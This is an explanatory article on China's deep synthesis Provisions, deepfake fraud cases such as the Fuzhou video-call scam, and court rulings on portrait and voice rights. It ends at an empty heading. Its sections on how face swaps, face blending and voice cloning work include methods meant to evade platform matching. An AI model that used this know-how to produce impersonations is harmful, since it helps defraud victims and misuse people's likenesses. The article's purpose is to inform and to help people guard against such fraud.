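# Zhu Wei on China's deep synthesis rules and AI face-swapping fraud

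## Who is Zhu Wei, and what are China's deep synthesis rules?

Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. China's national rules for internet services that do this, the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Provisions), have applied since 10 January 2023. Most public discussion of the Provisions concerns deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or recordings that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Scammers use deepfakes to pose as people their victims trust, and online sellers use them to put celebrities' faces on goods the celebrities never endorsed.

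Zhu Wei (朱巍), a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, is one of the academics who comment on such rules for the Chinese public. He belongs to the university's communication law research centre and speaks to the press about internet regulation. Many Chinese names written with other characters are also spelled "Zhu Wei", but news readers are more likely to confuse him with Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), who works on data and AI law at the same university and often comments on the same rules. A remark credited only to "a scholar at China University of Political Science and Law" could come from either of them.

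No statement by Zhu has been found on the Provisions as a whole, including what they added to Chinese law or left out. The opinions of Zhang and of the practising lawyers who wrote about the rules cannot be treated as his. Any account of what the Provisions changed therefore has to rely on their text, the older law around them and other commentators, cited by name.

### How a face swap and a cloned voice come about

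*Deepfakes and the law* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, describes deepfake systems as neural networks that train on pictures and sound and can then replicate a person's appearance and voice. *虚拟数字人系列之六* (2022), by 段, 徐 and 王, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, identifies autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as the main designs used for deep synthesis when the rules were in draft.

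An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the picture from that list. To swap two faces, a developer can train one compressor on both people and a separate rebuilder for each. The compressor learns what the two sets of pictures share, such as pose, expression and lighting, while each rebuilder learns one person's looks. Running a frame of person A through the compressor and then through person B's rebuilder produces B's face with A's expression. In a generative adversarial network, two networks are trained against each other. One makes images, the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve with training.

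A face swap also needs simple geometry. Yang Jinwei, who runs the AI authentication department at the Beijing company RealAI, explains the steps in *“换脸”之后 “融脸”又来* (2026), a report in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). The software takes a source face and a target face, lines up their key points (eyes, nose, corners of the mouth), corrects for the angle of the head, and renders the source face's texture over the target's head. There is always an original picture of the source face, and platforms can search for it.

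The newer practice of "face blending" (融脸) removes that original. An encoder turns each face into a vector of numbers that captures its outline, the placement of the features, the skin and the habitual expressions. The software then mixes several vectors by weight. With two faces, A and B, the mixture is w·A + (1 − w)·B, where w is between 0 and 1 and a higher w keeps more of A. A generative adversarial network or a diffusion model, which builds an image step by step out of random noise, generates a new face from the mixture. Yang says people do this because they want viewers to think of the star at once and the platform's matching tools to find nothing. In November 2026 the actor Peng Yuchang became a trending topic on the social network Weibo after such a blend.

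Voice cloning works similarly. One network reduces a recording of the speaker to a vector that represents timbre and manner of speaking. A second network uses that vector and a written text to predict how the sound should change over time, and a final stage converts the prediction into audio. A variant called voice conversion starts from another person's live speech instead of a text. It keeps the words and timing but replaces the timbre, so it can be used in a phone call.

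None of this takes much skill now. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2026) reports in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that synthetic faces, voices and full-body performances improved during 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected a few years earlier. Reporters from 央视网, the state broadcaster's website, visited a Beijing AI company for *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026). A technician there only has to upload one portrait and one product picture and type a short description, and about five minutes later the system produces a finished sales video with spoken lines and music.

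### What the Provisions cover

The legal definition of deep synthesis covers much more than deepfakes. Article 23 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), lists six types of techniques but does not limit the definition to them.

| What the technique generates or edits | Examples in Article 23 |
|---|---|
| Text | Composing passages, changing style, question-and-answer dialogue |
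| Speech | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, editing a voice's attributes |
| Other sound | Music, ambient sound |
| Faces and bodies in images and video | Face generation, face replacement, control of expression or posture |
| Everything else in images and video | Image generation, enhancement, restoration |
| Digital characters and virtual scenes | 3D reconstruction, digital simulation |

Face swaps and voice cloning fall under the second and fourth rows. Face blending also falls under the fourth, because Article 23 names both the generation and the replacement of faces, so the rules apply despite the technical difference Yang describes. The first row, which covers chatbots, has turned out to matter at least as much. Regulators issued the Provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

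The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室), the national internet regulator, adopted the Provisions on 3 November 2022 with the agreement of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The internet regulator coordinates supervision, while the telecommunications authorities and the police each act within their own remit. Local offices divide the work in the same way. The Provisions are a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Article 2, those laws and regulations therefore prevail wherever they provide otherwise.

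The Provisions distinguish three roles, any of which an organisation or individual can hold. A service provider offers deep synthesis to users, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind the service, and a user makes, copies, publishes or spreads information with it. If a company licenses a voice-cloning model to a phone app, the company is the technical supporter, the app's operator is the service provider, and anyone who makes a clip with the app is a user. A firm that runs its own model in its own app is both provider and supporter. The Provisions also require app stores to check the deep synthesis apps they list.

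The regulator seems to have added a separate category for technical supporters late in the drafting. It published a draft for comment on 28 January 2022, which Rogier Creemers translated into English for DigiChina's *Translation* (2022). When 段 and colleagues summarised the draft that August, they described the information security duties of two parties, providers and users. The final text explicitly addresses the supplier of the model, which matters because many apps rent their technology.

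Article 2 limits the Provisions to the use of deep synthesis to provide internet information services within mainland China. A person who downloads a face-swap program and runs it on a private computer is not using anyone's online service, so there is no provider to check that person's identity, label the output or keep a record. The Provisions' preventive measures therefore mostly do not apply, though criminal law on fraud and the Civil Code's protection of a person's image still cover what the person does with the result.

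### What was already law

Sixth Tone's *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting ‘Deepfakes’*, a news report on the release of the Provisions, presents them as an attempt to refine and implement a broad framework that earlier laws had set up. 段 and colleagues point to general clauses on synthetic content in three earlier sets of rules, which cover online content, recommendation algorithms, and online audio and video.

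The Provisions build directly on the audio and video rules, which regulators released in November 2019 and which took effect at the start of 2020. Those rules required a prominent label on inauthentic audio or video made with deep learning or virtual reality, banned the use of such techniques for fake news, and called for a security assessment before certain new services went online. However, they covered only audio and video, and included little about the tools themselves. The Provisions extended labelling to text, still images and virtual scenes, and shifted part of the regulatory burden to training data, algorithm review and the companies that supply the models.

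The Provisions take their treatment of faces and voices from the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. That law classes biometric data as sensitive and requires separate consent for its use, meaning consent for that use alone and not as part of general terms of service. Article 14 of the Provisions applies this requirement to face and voice editing. A provider that offers such editing must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. The English summary in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws, shortens this to a duty to notify the individual and omits that the user, not the company, must ask for consent.

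The 25 articles fall into five chapters. Articles 1 to 5 set out the purpose, scope, regulators and general principles. Articles 6 to 13 ban illegal content and fake news and list providers' everyday duties, including registering users under their real identities, reviewing content and running complaint channels. Articles 14 to 18 cover data and technology, including consent and labels. Articles 19 to 22 cover filing algorithms with the regulator, security assessments, inspections and liability. Articles 23 to 25 contain the definitions, a cross-reference to publishing and broadcasting rules, and the starting date. The Provisions set no fines themselves. Article 22 refers the authorities to other laws and regulations for penalties, so the force of each duty depends on whether a higher-ranking law punishes its breach.

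### Protection or control?

The rules have also been read critically. Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi did so in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, when the rules were still a draft, and their title, *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, states their thesis. In *中共黨國體制下維護清朗網路空間的新征程*, the Taiwanese political scientist Hung Chin-fu, 洪 (2023), goes further and treats the Provisions as part of the party-state's general control of online speech. Hung discusses them alongside a Spring Festival campaign that the same regulator ran from 18 January to the end of February 2023. Its announced targets included fraud and gambling, but also false accounts of visits home that spread anxiety or dwelt on the dark side of society. In Hung's view, the official aim of protecting internet users concealed an effort to prevent renewed criticism after the hardships of the zero-Covid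 years and the "white paper" protests of late 2022.

The campaign is good evidence of what the regulator wanted from the internet that winter, but weaker evidence about the Provisions, which were drafted by January 2022 and adopted on 3 November, before the protests. The wording of the articles supports the critics more strongly. Article 1 puts socialist core values, national security and the public interest ahead of the rights of citizens. Article 4 requires services to keep to the correct political direction, and Article 6 forbids uses that harm the image of the state. Under Article 19, a provider must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". That test measures political reach, so a face-swap tool used to ruin one private person at a time might not meet it.

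Graham Webster runs the DigiChina Project at Stanford University and edited its translation of the draft. According to Fortune (2023), he argues that the world can learn from China's attempt to regulate deepfakes, even though China's political system and its government's goals differ greatly from those of many other countries. The most obvious rule to learn from is the duty to label synthetic content prominently where people might take it for real. Viewers in any country benefit from knowing that a video is synthetic, and the European Union included a disclosure duty for deepfakes in its AI Act in 2024.

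These positions are partly compatible, since Webster does not deny the political purpose. The disagreement is over whether the labelling rule can be separated from the rules around it. In China, the same text requires real-identity registration, which makes it easier to trace a labelled clip to a named user, so a government that copied only the label would have a milder rule. Someone who has lost money to a cloned voice may want that traceability, but the Provisions give the police the same means to trace a satirical video of an official, and the person who made it has good reason to fear that.

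The state's conduct also makes it harder to read the Provisions as protective. Jamestown Foundation's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis of influence operations in 2024, describes Beijing as fearing that deepfakes threaten stability at home while wanting to use them in influence campaigns abroad. AGORA classifies the Provisions as applying primarily to the private sector rather than to government.

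## How do face-swap and voice-cloning scams work, and can the rules stop them?

No remark by Zhu Wei on face-swap or voice-cloning fraud has turned up. When these scams became national news in May 2023, reporters quoted Zhang Linghan, another scholar at his university. 李 (2023), in *4.3 million yuan “Deepfake” scam sparks AI-powered crime fears in China*, cites Zhang's argument that the public trusts photographs and video far more than text, and that deep synthesis overturns this trust because it can fake both. The cases from that spring support this argument, although the fake picture played only a small part in them.

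### Fuzhou and Anqing, April 2023

On 20 April 2023 a businessman named Guo, in the south-eastern city of Fuzhou, took a video call on the messaging app WeChat. The caller looked and sounded like a friend of his. He said that someone he knew was bidding for a contract in another city and needed a deposit of 4.3 million yuan, about $622,000. As 李 reconstructs it from police accounts, the fraud went through these steps:

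| Step | What happened | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraudster took over the friend's WeChat account | Account theft |
| 2 | He called Guo from it on video | Face swap and voice cloning |
| 3 | He asked for help with an urgent deposit | A cover story |
| 4 | He took Guo's account number and sent a screenshot of a payment to it | A forged record |
| 5 | Guo sent 4.3 million yuan from his company's account in two payments | An ordinary bank transfer |
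| 6 | Part of the money moved on to other accounts | Moving the proceeds |

Only the second step needed AI. It defeated the one check Guo made. He said afterwards that he let down his guard because he had verified the face and the voice. The stolen account mattered about as much, because it meant the call came from a contact he already had. The screenshot then led him to think he was only passing on money he had already received. Looking at his balance would have exposed the lie, but he did not do so.

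Guo learned the truth when he contacted the real friend. Police in Fuzhou and in Baotou, the northern city where the receiving bank was, got the bank to block 3.3684 million yuan, or 78 per cent of the total. The other 931,600 yuan was gone, and police were still trying to trace it when Li wrote.

A week later a man surnamed He, in the eastern city of Anqing, lost 2.45 million yuan to a much simpler fake. A WeChat "friend" made a nine-second video call in which he appeared to be sitting in a meeting room. Just as the victim was about to ask a question, the caller hung up. He explained that he was in a meeting and moved the conversation to QQ, another messaging service, where he sent a written request for money to cover a tender. Police arrested three suspects the next day, and on 22 May they returned 1.32 million yuan to the victim.

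The short call probably made the fraud easier. Xiao Zihao, a co-founder of RealAI, told the magazine 新民周刊 (Xinmin Weekly) in June 2023 that one way to fake a face in a video chat is to play a clip prepared in advance. The caller cannot answer questions with such a clip, so he has to end the call before the victim asks any. A live face swap lets the caller hold a conversation, but it takes more preparation. Wu Kegang, who heads the anti-fraud centre of the Ningxia regional police, said in *AI诈骗形式多样* (2025) that training the model required many photographs of the impersonated person from different angles.

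### Cloned grandsons and a six-year romance

Voice cloning needs even less material. The legal commentator Zheng Youde (郑友德) writes in *依法严惩AI仿声诈骗，筑牢金融安全防线* (2026) that three to ten seconds of speech is enough. Zheng describes three frauds in Huangshi, in central China, in 2025. The criminals copied the voices of old people's grandsons to claim that the grandsons had injured a classmate and needed money to get out of trouble. Three victims lost a total of 60,000 yuan.

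The same case appears to have come up at a Supreme People's Court press conference in February 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *AI驱动杀猪盘诈骗案频发，单案最高涉案金额达2000万元* (2026), the main offender was abroad, and a local accomplice went to the homes of old people living alone and dialled the number for them. They then heard a cloned voice on the phone, so their grandson seemed to be vouching for a stranger they would ordinarily have suspected.

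Fraudsters can also use a synthetic face to keep a long deception going. CCTV热线12's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026) describes a man in Shandong who believed for six years that he had a rich girlfriend online. The woman was actually married with a child and short of money. She animated the face on a fake identity card for their video chats, and later produced a synthetic recording of a "brother" who said the family would receive 600,000 yuan for a factory due for demolition. The man sent her more than 130,000 yuan in half a year and discovered the deception only when a debt collector for an online lender called him.

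### Fooling a face check

Other criminals use synthetic faces to deceive software. CCTV热线12 also reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against two men who used synthetic moving faces to pass apps' checks that a live person is present. They broke into nearly 30 shopping accounts to steal information, and registered accounts in other people's names and sold them. The court ordered them to apologize publicly and pay damages for harming the public interest. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, records four arrests in the case and earnings of about 200,000 yuan.

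A group in Jiaozhou, near Qingdao, worked on a larger scale. In *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that police arrested 14 people and seized more than 50,000 synthetic face videos. The group had bought names, identity numbers and photographs for 5 to 10 yuan a set, and had sold more than 80,000 verified accounts. Buyers used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites, because platforms let verified accounts post more freely. In Changsha, a university student went to prison after using similar videos to get past payment platforms' checks and helping steal more than 50,000 yuan from bank accounts, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026).

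### How common are these scams?

After the Fuzhou case, a hashtag claiming that AI scams were "exploding across the country" drew more than 180 million views on Weibo in a day. The police denied the claim. According to a digest of Xinhua's reporting in *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), they put the number of such cases nationwide at fewer than ten. If so, the cases in Fuzhou and Anqing, together with a 6,000-yuan fraud in Changzhou that the press also covered, made up at least a third of the national total, but people took them for a small sample.

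An officer on the Ministry of Public Security's panel of experts said in the same report that the method had not spread because each attempt took a lot of work. The fraudster had to collect pictures and recordings of one person, steal that person's WeChat account, and know enough about the victim and the victim's relationship with that person to make the request believable. The police still expected the danger to grow, and officials at the industry ministry pointed out that the software was already moving to ordinary phones and needed fewer samples.

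The numbers have since risen. 虎嗅网, citing the newspaper 经济观察报, gives a ministry figure from September 2026 of more than 300 face-swap fraud cases solved, involving over 500 million yuan, with up to 20 million in a single case. The Beijing lawyer Meng Bo (孟博), in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* (2026), treats this as a running total up to that month. Zheng cites media reports of another ministry figure, a 45 per cent rise in face-swap and voice-cloning fraud in 2026 over the year before, but doesn't give the number of cases.

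Even so, these scams are a tiny part of Chinese fraud. Police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases of all kinds in 2025, according to AIX财经's *我被AI诈骗盯上了* (2026). If all 300 face-swap cases had fallen in that year, they would still have been only about one in 860. They are expensive, though, averaging roughly 1.7 million yuan per case. That average suggests that the tally leans towards large frauds, and that a smaller loss like the one in Changzhou may often go unsolved or be recorded as ordinary impersonation. A victim who heard a voice once on the telephone has no recording to prove it was synthetic.

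### What the Provisions can prevent

The identity checks and labels in the Provisions can make fraud harder when the fraudster uses an ordinary Chinese app. Some apps go further. Zheng mentions that the video editor Jianying (剪映) now clones a voice only after the speaker has read aloud text shown in the app. A scammer with only a few seconds of someone's recorded speech should fail that test.

A determined criminal can use tools that the Provisions do little to control. Open-source face-swap and voice software was already mature in 2023, and private use of it mostly falls outside the Provisions. The Jiaozhou group used foreign AI tools, worked through servers abroad and took payment mostly in virtual currency, all of which made the investigation harder, according to Xinhua. Chinese regulators had little power over the makers of those tools. The police still caught the users by tracing money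 and data across four provinces, but this was ordinary detective work that owed little to the Provisions.

The group also weakened the Provisions by selling accounts verified with other people's faces. Registration under real identities helps the police only if the name on an account belongs to the person using it.

Foreign software is only part of the problem. For *AI诈骗“围猎”老年人，25元AI换脸换声，某些平台几乎无监管* (2026), a reporter at the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) searched for face swaps on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. One seller refused to fake a celebrity because stars have portrait rights, but agreed to fake an ordinary person, who has the same rights. The seller charged 19.9 yuan, or 25 with the voice, for a clip made from one photograph within half an hour. The reporter bought two clips and posted them on several short-video platforms, which published them without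 any AI label. Other shopping sites showed a warning about the anti-fraud law for the same search. An individual who sells face swaps to the public seems to fit the Provisions' definition of a service provider, and the marketplace and video platforms are all Chinese companies, so the rules appear to have covered this sale, but nobody enforced them.

### Criminal law and the people who help

China has no separate crime of deepfake fraud. In June 2023 Zang Tiewei, a spokesperson for the national legislature's legal commission, said that fraud with a swapped face was fundamentally no different from older fraud. According to Global Times' *China’s legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023), Zang said that the Criminal Law already covers the fraudsters and that the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, passed in September 2022, provides penalties for those who supply the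 technology. Article 266 of the Criminal Law sets the punishment for fraud mainly by the amount taken. For fraud in general, Meng explains, each province fixes its own thresholds within national bands. For telecom and online fraud, a 2016 opinion by the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security applies the lowest figure of each band throughout the country:

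| Threshold | Main penalty | Cases of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 yuan | Up to 3 years in prison | Changzhou |
| 30,000 yuan | 3 to 10 years | The Shandong romance |
| 500,000 yuan | 10 years to life | Fuzhou, Anqing |

Courts add together the amounts from unpunished telecom frauds that a person has committed within two years, so a repeat offender can be punished even if each sum was small. Using AI does not in itself increase the sentence.

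The law is less predictable for people who never speak to the victim. Someone who makes the clip or supplies the software may count as an accomplice to the fraud, which can mean life imprisonment, or may be guilty only of assisting online crime, which carries at most three years. 虎嗅网 explains that this depends on how much the person knew. Suppliers will claim to have known nothing, so Meng says that courts look at the price, how the parties dealt with each other and their messages. The Xianyu seller's price of 25 yuan would be weak evidence that the seller knew about the fraud, since a joke video might cost the same.

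Courts also sentence whoever the police can reach. In the Huangshi case, a defendant named Wu received two years and one month in prison and a fine of 15,000 yuan. If Wu was the accomplice who visited the victims, the person who ran the cloned voice from abroad was still out of reach.

### What people can do

The Internet Society of China advises anyone who gets a request for money to call the person back on their own phone number and never to rely on a single channel. This works however convincing the fake is. In Fuzhou, the face, the voice and the request all came through one stolen account, and a call to the friend's usual number would have reached the friend. Police likewise tell older people to hang up and call the family member themselves. This is harder when an accomplice is in the room, as happened in Huangshi.

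Delaying a transfer gives the victim time to discover the fraud. The 2023 Xinhua digest recommends setting transfers to arrive after 2 or 24 hours when the sender cannot confirm who is asking. Guo and the Anqing victim each discovered the fraud as soon as they contacted the real friend, so a day's delay would probably have saved most of what they lost. Anyone who has already paid should go straight to the police. 虎嗅网 warns that people online who offer to hack the money back are almost always running a second scam.

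Advice on spotting a fake has aged less well. In 2023 experts told people to watch for odd blinking, teeth with unnaturally neat edges and lips out of step with the words, but Lyu reports that synthetic faces have improved greatly since. In *以假乱真的AI诈骗，如何防范？* (2025), Wu Kegang suggests asking the caller to touch their nose or wave a hand in front of their face, because a live swap may lag or distort. Zhang Lincai, whose company demonstrates these scams for fraud-prevention campaigns, still recommended a similar test in comments to 第一财经 in September 2026. The test can expose a poor fake, but passing it proves little, and the nine-second call in Anqing was too short to try it.

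Wu also suggests asking for private information, such as a birthday or phone number. Those are poor choices because criminals buy such details, and a Chinese identity number contains the date of birth. Zhang Lincai recommends asking about a shared memory, which is much harder to buy.

None of this helps the owner of an account that someone has opened or broken into with a synthetic face, because the owner never receives a call. In these cases, the company that runs the face check has to stop the fraud. Hu Changlong, a law professor at Shandong University, told Xinhua that police and internet companies should warn each other of weaknesses and develop detection software together. This work would have to be continuous because, as 虎嗅网 notes, better generators keep undermining the assumptions detectors rely on.

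## When may someone's face or voice be used?

China's Civil Code lets people decide who may make, use or publish a recognisable image of them, with a few exceptions for purposes such as teaching, research and news reporting. Disputes over face swaps and cloned voices are therefore almost always about consent. The law and court decisions are much better documented than Zhu Wei's views on the subject. There are no known remarks by him on what counts as valid consent, or on ZAO, the 2019 app that caused a public outcry over the issue.

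### Whose consent counts

ZAO users uploaded photographs of themselves and chose a clip of a film star such as Leonardo DiCaprio or Marilyn Monroe, and the app replaced the star's face with theirs. CNN (2019) reported that it became the most downloaded free app in China's iOS store within two days of its release. Users then noticed that the terms of service allowed the company to sell their photos and videos, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese ‘Deepfake’ App Censured Over Privacy Concerns*. Zhao (2019) reported in *Face-Swap App Zao Apologizes for User ‘Confusion’ and Promises Data Protection* that ZAO apologised a few days later and promised not to store anyone's facial information.

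By accepting those terms, a user could at most permit the use of their own face, not that of the actor in the clip. Today the terms would be a weak basis for using even the user's own face, because accepting them would not count as separate consent under the Personal Information Protection Law.

Article 14 of the Provisions leaves it to users to notify anyone else whose face or voice they edit and to get that person's separate consent. Service providers and technical supporters must both prompt users to do this, but the official text does not require them to check whether users asked. A pop-up notice that every user ignored might therefore satisfy the article's wording.

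Article 14 also has a gap, because it covers functions that "edit" faces and voices, whereas Article 15, on security assessments, and Article 17, on labels, cover both generating and editing. A tool that draws a film star from a typed name arguably doesn't edit anybody. In *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责*, Zheng Chao (2026) cites tests by the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) in which several image generators produced highly recognisable people from a name alone. The Civil Code still applies to the resulting picture, but the tool's maker may have no duty under Article 14 to mention consent.

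A company cannot use Article 14 to pass all responsibility to its users. *涉人工智能典型案例*, a collection of the Beijing Internet Court's AI rulings (2025), summarises a case in which users of a bookkeeping app created "AI companions" with the name and photographs of a celebrity called He. The app sorted these characters, recommended them to other users and supplied them with flirtatious lines. The celebrity had not agreed to any of this. The court held the company itself liable because its design had organised and encouraged the use of He's identity.

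### Portrait, voice and personal information

A person who objects to a deepfake can rely on three kinds of protection, and the facts needed for each are different.

| Protection | Legal basis | What the person has to show | Main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait right | Civil Code, Articles 1018 and 1019 | People can recognise them in the image | Peng, 2023 |
| Voice | Civil Code, Article 1023, which applies the portrait rules by analogy | People can recognise them from the sound | Yin, 2024 |
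| Personal information | Personal Information Protection Law | Someone handled their data without consent or another legal basis | Liao, 2024 |

Unlike portrait and voice claims, which depend on the finished clip, a personal information claim depends on how the clip was made, so it can succeed even if nobody would recognise the person in the result.

The clearest example is the case of Liao, who made short videos in traditional Chinese costume and had a large following. The operator of a face-swap app took the videos, replaced Liao's face with other faces, and offered the results to paying members as templates where they could insert their own faces. Liao and another model, Wu, sued, and the Beijing Internet Court decided both cases on 20 June 2024.

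The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts, but the court rejected the portrait claim. It reasoned that, unlike a face, these things can be separated from the person, and that an ordinary viewer would think the figure in the template was someone else.

Liao won his claim over personal information. To make a template, the operator had to collect videos showing Liao's face, and the software had to merge features from a new photograph with the facial features and expressions in the original footage. The court treated this as processing Liao's personal information, which the operator had done without consent. The operator argued that another company had supplied the face-swap technology. The court rejected this defense because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains, the operator had decided how and how far to process the data. The videos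 were already public, but this did not excuse the operator because they carried a notice that paid software was not licensed to use them.

Peng, whose face was still visible, won on the portrait right, unlike Liao, whose face was gone. A software company in Chongqing had put Peng's portrait into its app so that paying members could make clips with Peng's face. According to a case summary by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, Peng asked for more than 50,000 yuan. On 19 May 2023 the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court awarded Peng an apology and 3,000 yuan.

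A single face swap can therefore infringe the rights of two people. The person whose face is added can complain that the public recognises them in the video, and may also have a data claim because the software has to analyse their face. The person whose face is replaced can complain that someone processed their facial data to remove it.

The ruling for Liao is sensible about faces but does not fit the harm well. The app mostly took Liao's work, including the costume, the performance and the filming. The court left claims over creative work to whoever holds the rights in the videos, so a model who does not own the footage could win an apology for the use of their data but get nothing for the performance.

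### A recording is not permission to clone

Yin, a voice actor, discovered that a voice very like Yin's was narrating works on several well-known apps. The court traced it to recordings Yin had made for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. That company passed the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product and sold it through a cloud platform. Another business bought access and put the voice into its own service.

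The media company argued in effect that its copyright gave it the right to do this. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court disagreed, because owning a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. The businesses that had resold or bought the finished product were not at fault and owed no damages, although the one using the voice in its service had to apologise. China Justice Observer (2025) reported that the Supreme People's Court later chose this case and Peng's as models for other courts.

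The test for a voice is whether the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it to the speaker by its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. The speaker does not have to be famous. In another case, a livestream seller advertised books by combining Li's lectures on education and parenting with a cloned voice, and the same court ruled for Li. The legal guide publisher Chambers (2026) points out that it was enough for Li to be known only within education. Recognition still has to be proved, however, and the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk discusses a later ruling in which an AI voice did not infringe anyone's rights.

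Employing someone does not give a company consent to use their voice either. In *离职员工声音被AI化用于配音，是合法使用吗？*, Yu Jianhua (2026) describes a company that used an AI version of a former employee's voice for dubbing. A district court in Hangzhou found that the company had not obtained the employee's informed consent.

### "I made no money" and "I labelled it"

Before 2021, Chinese civil law prohibited the use of someone's portrait without consent only if the purpose was profit. The Civil Code dropped that condition, so a person who makes a face swap as a joke can now infringe the portrait right unless an exception applies.

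In a WeChat group for photographers, a member named Sun used AI software to turn the profile picture of another member, Cheng, into a cartoon figure in revealing clothes, and posted it to the group. Cheng objected repeatedly. Sun then sent Cheng more pictures privately, including one with three arms. The Beijing Internet Court found that the group post infringed Cheng's portrait right and reputation, even though Sun was not selling anything and only a small group saw it. A cartoon was enough because other members had recognised Cheng from the shape of the face, the pose and the conversation around the picture. The court also found that the private pictures violated Cheng's dignity, though nobody else saw them.

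An "AI-generated" label does not excuse using someone's face or voice without permission, because telling viewers how a video was made doesn't mean the person shown agreed to it. 央视网 reported in October 2026 that several suspected infringing videos carried such labels, including one that used the actress Wu Yue's face and voice to sell skin cream. The product had sold 16,492 units, worth an estimated 1.3 million yuan or more. A court might find that a clear label meant fewer viewers were deceived, which could matter for reputation or damages.

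### The defence of coincidence

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for an actress whose face had appeared on a character in a 44-episode short drama. Cao (2026), in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*, does not name her, but Zheng Chao and Chambers both identify the plaintiff in that month's case as Dilraba Dilmurat, one of China's best-known actresses. The OECD incident record *Unauthorized AI Face-Swap Sparks Legal Fury in China* (2025) describes a short drama, possibly the same one, that had put her face on another actress.

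The producer argued that the likeness was accidental, because it had typed in no prompts about her and some of the many generated faces were bound to resemble real people. An image model can in principle produce a near-match nobody asked for, but the producer could not demonstrate in court how it had made the character, citing technical problems. Viewers' comments also showed that they had taken the character for her. Judge Zhao Qi held that a face may differ slightly from the original and still infringe if the public recognises it. The company that showed the drama was also liable because it had not reviewed the content.

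The producer's failure to reproduce its process matters for later cases because a plaintiff cannot look inside a studio's computers. If a court expects the studio to show its prompts and source images, and gives its account less weight when it cannot, claiming coincidence becomes a much riskier defence.

### Blended faces

This reasoning is harder to apply to the blended faces of November 2026, because a court may have no single original to compare them with. In one clip, an intern who called himself a scapegoat had features, expressions and a voice that many viewers took for those of the actor Peng Yuchang (no relation to the Chongqing case), and the clip made Peng a trending topic. Peng's studio alleged infringement of both his portrait right and his personal information.

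Commentators disagree about how hard it is to judge cases involving blended faces. *一张“融出来”的明星脸，藏不住侵权的本质* (2026), a comment in 新京报 (Beijing News), insists that there is no grey area and that the maker needs consent if the public can identify a particular person. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 Opinion on AI disputes supports this, since it treats an unauthorised digital figure of an identifiable person as an infringement. However, in Zhang Yi's *AI时代，你的脸还属于自己吗？* (2026), the lawyer Zeng Mingquan says that blending leaves far more room for doubt than face-swapping, because the result is closer to an imitation and may not clearly point to anyone.

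Both are right, because the rule is clear but whether a given face meets it is a question of degree. As a maker reduces one actor's share of a blended face, viewers eventually stop thinking of that actor. No law sets that point as a percentage, and none sensibly could, since even a small share might preserve a mouth distinctive enough to recognize.

Ruan Shenyu (2026), a law scholar at Renmin University, argues in *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准* that courts leave too much to the individual judge when they decide recognisability by weighing the circumstances generally. Ruan argues that the test should instead depend on which of the three interests behind the portrait right is at stake (dignity, identity or property). This approach seems useful for blended faces, because a producer who wants viewers to think of a star is exploiting the star's commercial value even if no viewer believes the star took part.

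Ordinary people have more trouble proving their case. In *侵权“融脸”易 维权“护脸”难*, Zhang Xiaojian (2026) interviewed Qiqi, a blogger from Chongqing who learned from a stranger that a character in an AI drama looked like her. The character had moles in the same places, and its hair and the details of its clothes were almost identical to those in her published photographs. The drama had more than 150,000 likes by then, but most of the people who liked it had presumably never seen Qiqi and could not have recognised her.

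Qiqi's position is better than it may appear. According to Zheng Chao, the Beijing Internet Court has said in a face-swap drama case that recognition by a specific group is enough, so recognition by her followers might suffice. The matching moles suggest that someone used her pictures. She could also argue, as Liao did, that feeding her photographs into the software was unlawful processing, whatever the final face looked like. For that argument, she would need evidence of what the producer put in, which the producer holds.

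Few of these disputes have reached judgment. Two women alleged that the drama *桃花簪* ("Peach Blossom Hairpin") took their faces from photographs they had posted online. One, a blogger who wears historical costume, appeared as a greedy character, and the other, a model known as Qihai, appeared as a violent villain. The blogger settled before trial, and Qihai's case was still pending in late November. A Beijing court had recently heard the actress Zhao Liying's suit against the operator of a short-drama platform, but that case was also still pending. The actors of the 1987 television series *Dream of the Red Chamber* have a similar complaint about an AI drama that allegedly copied 17 of them. Some of those actors have died, but the Civil Code allows close relatives to defend a dead person's portrait.

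### What a licence covers

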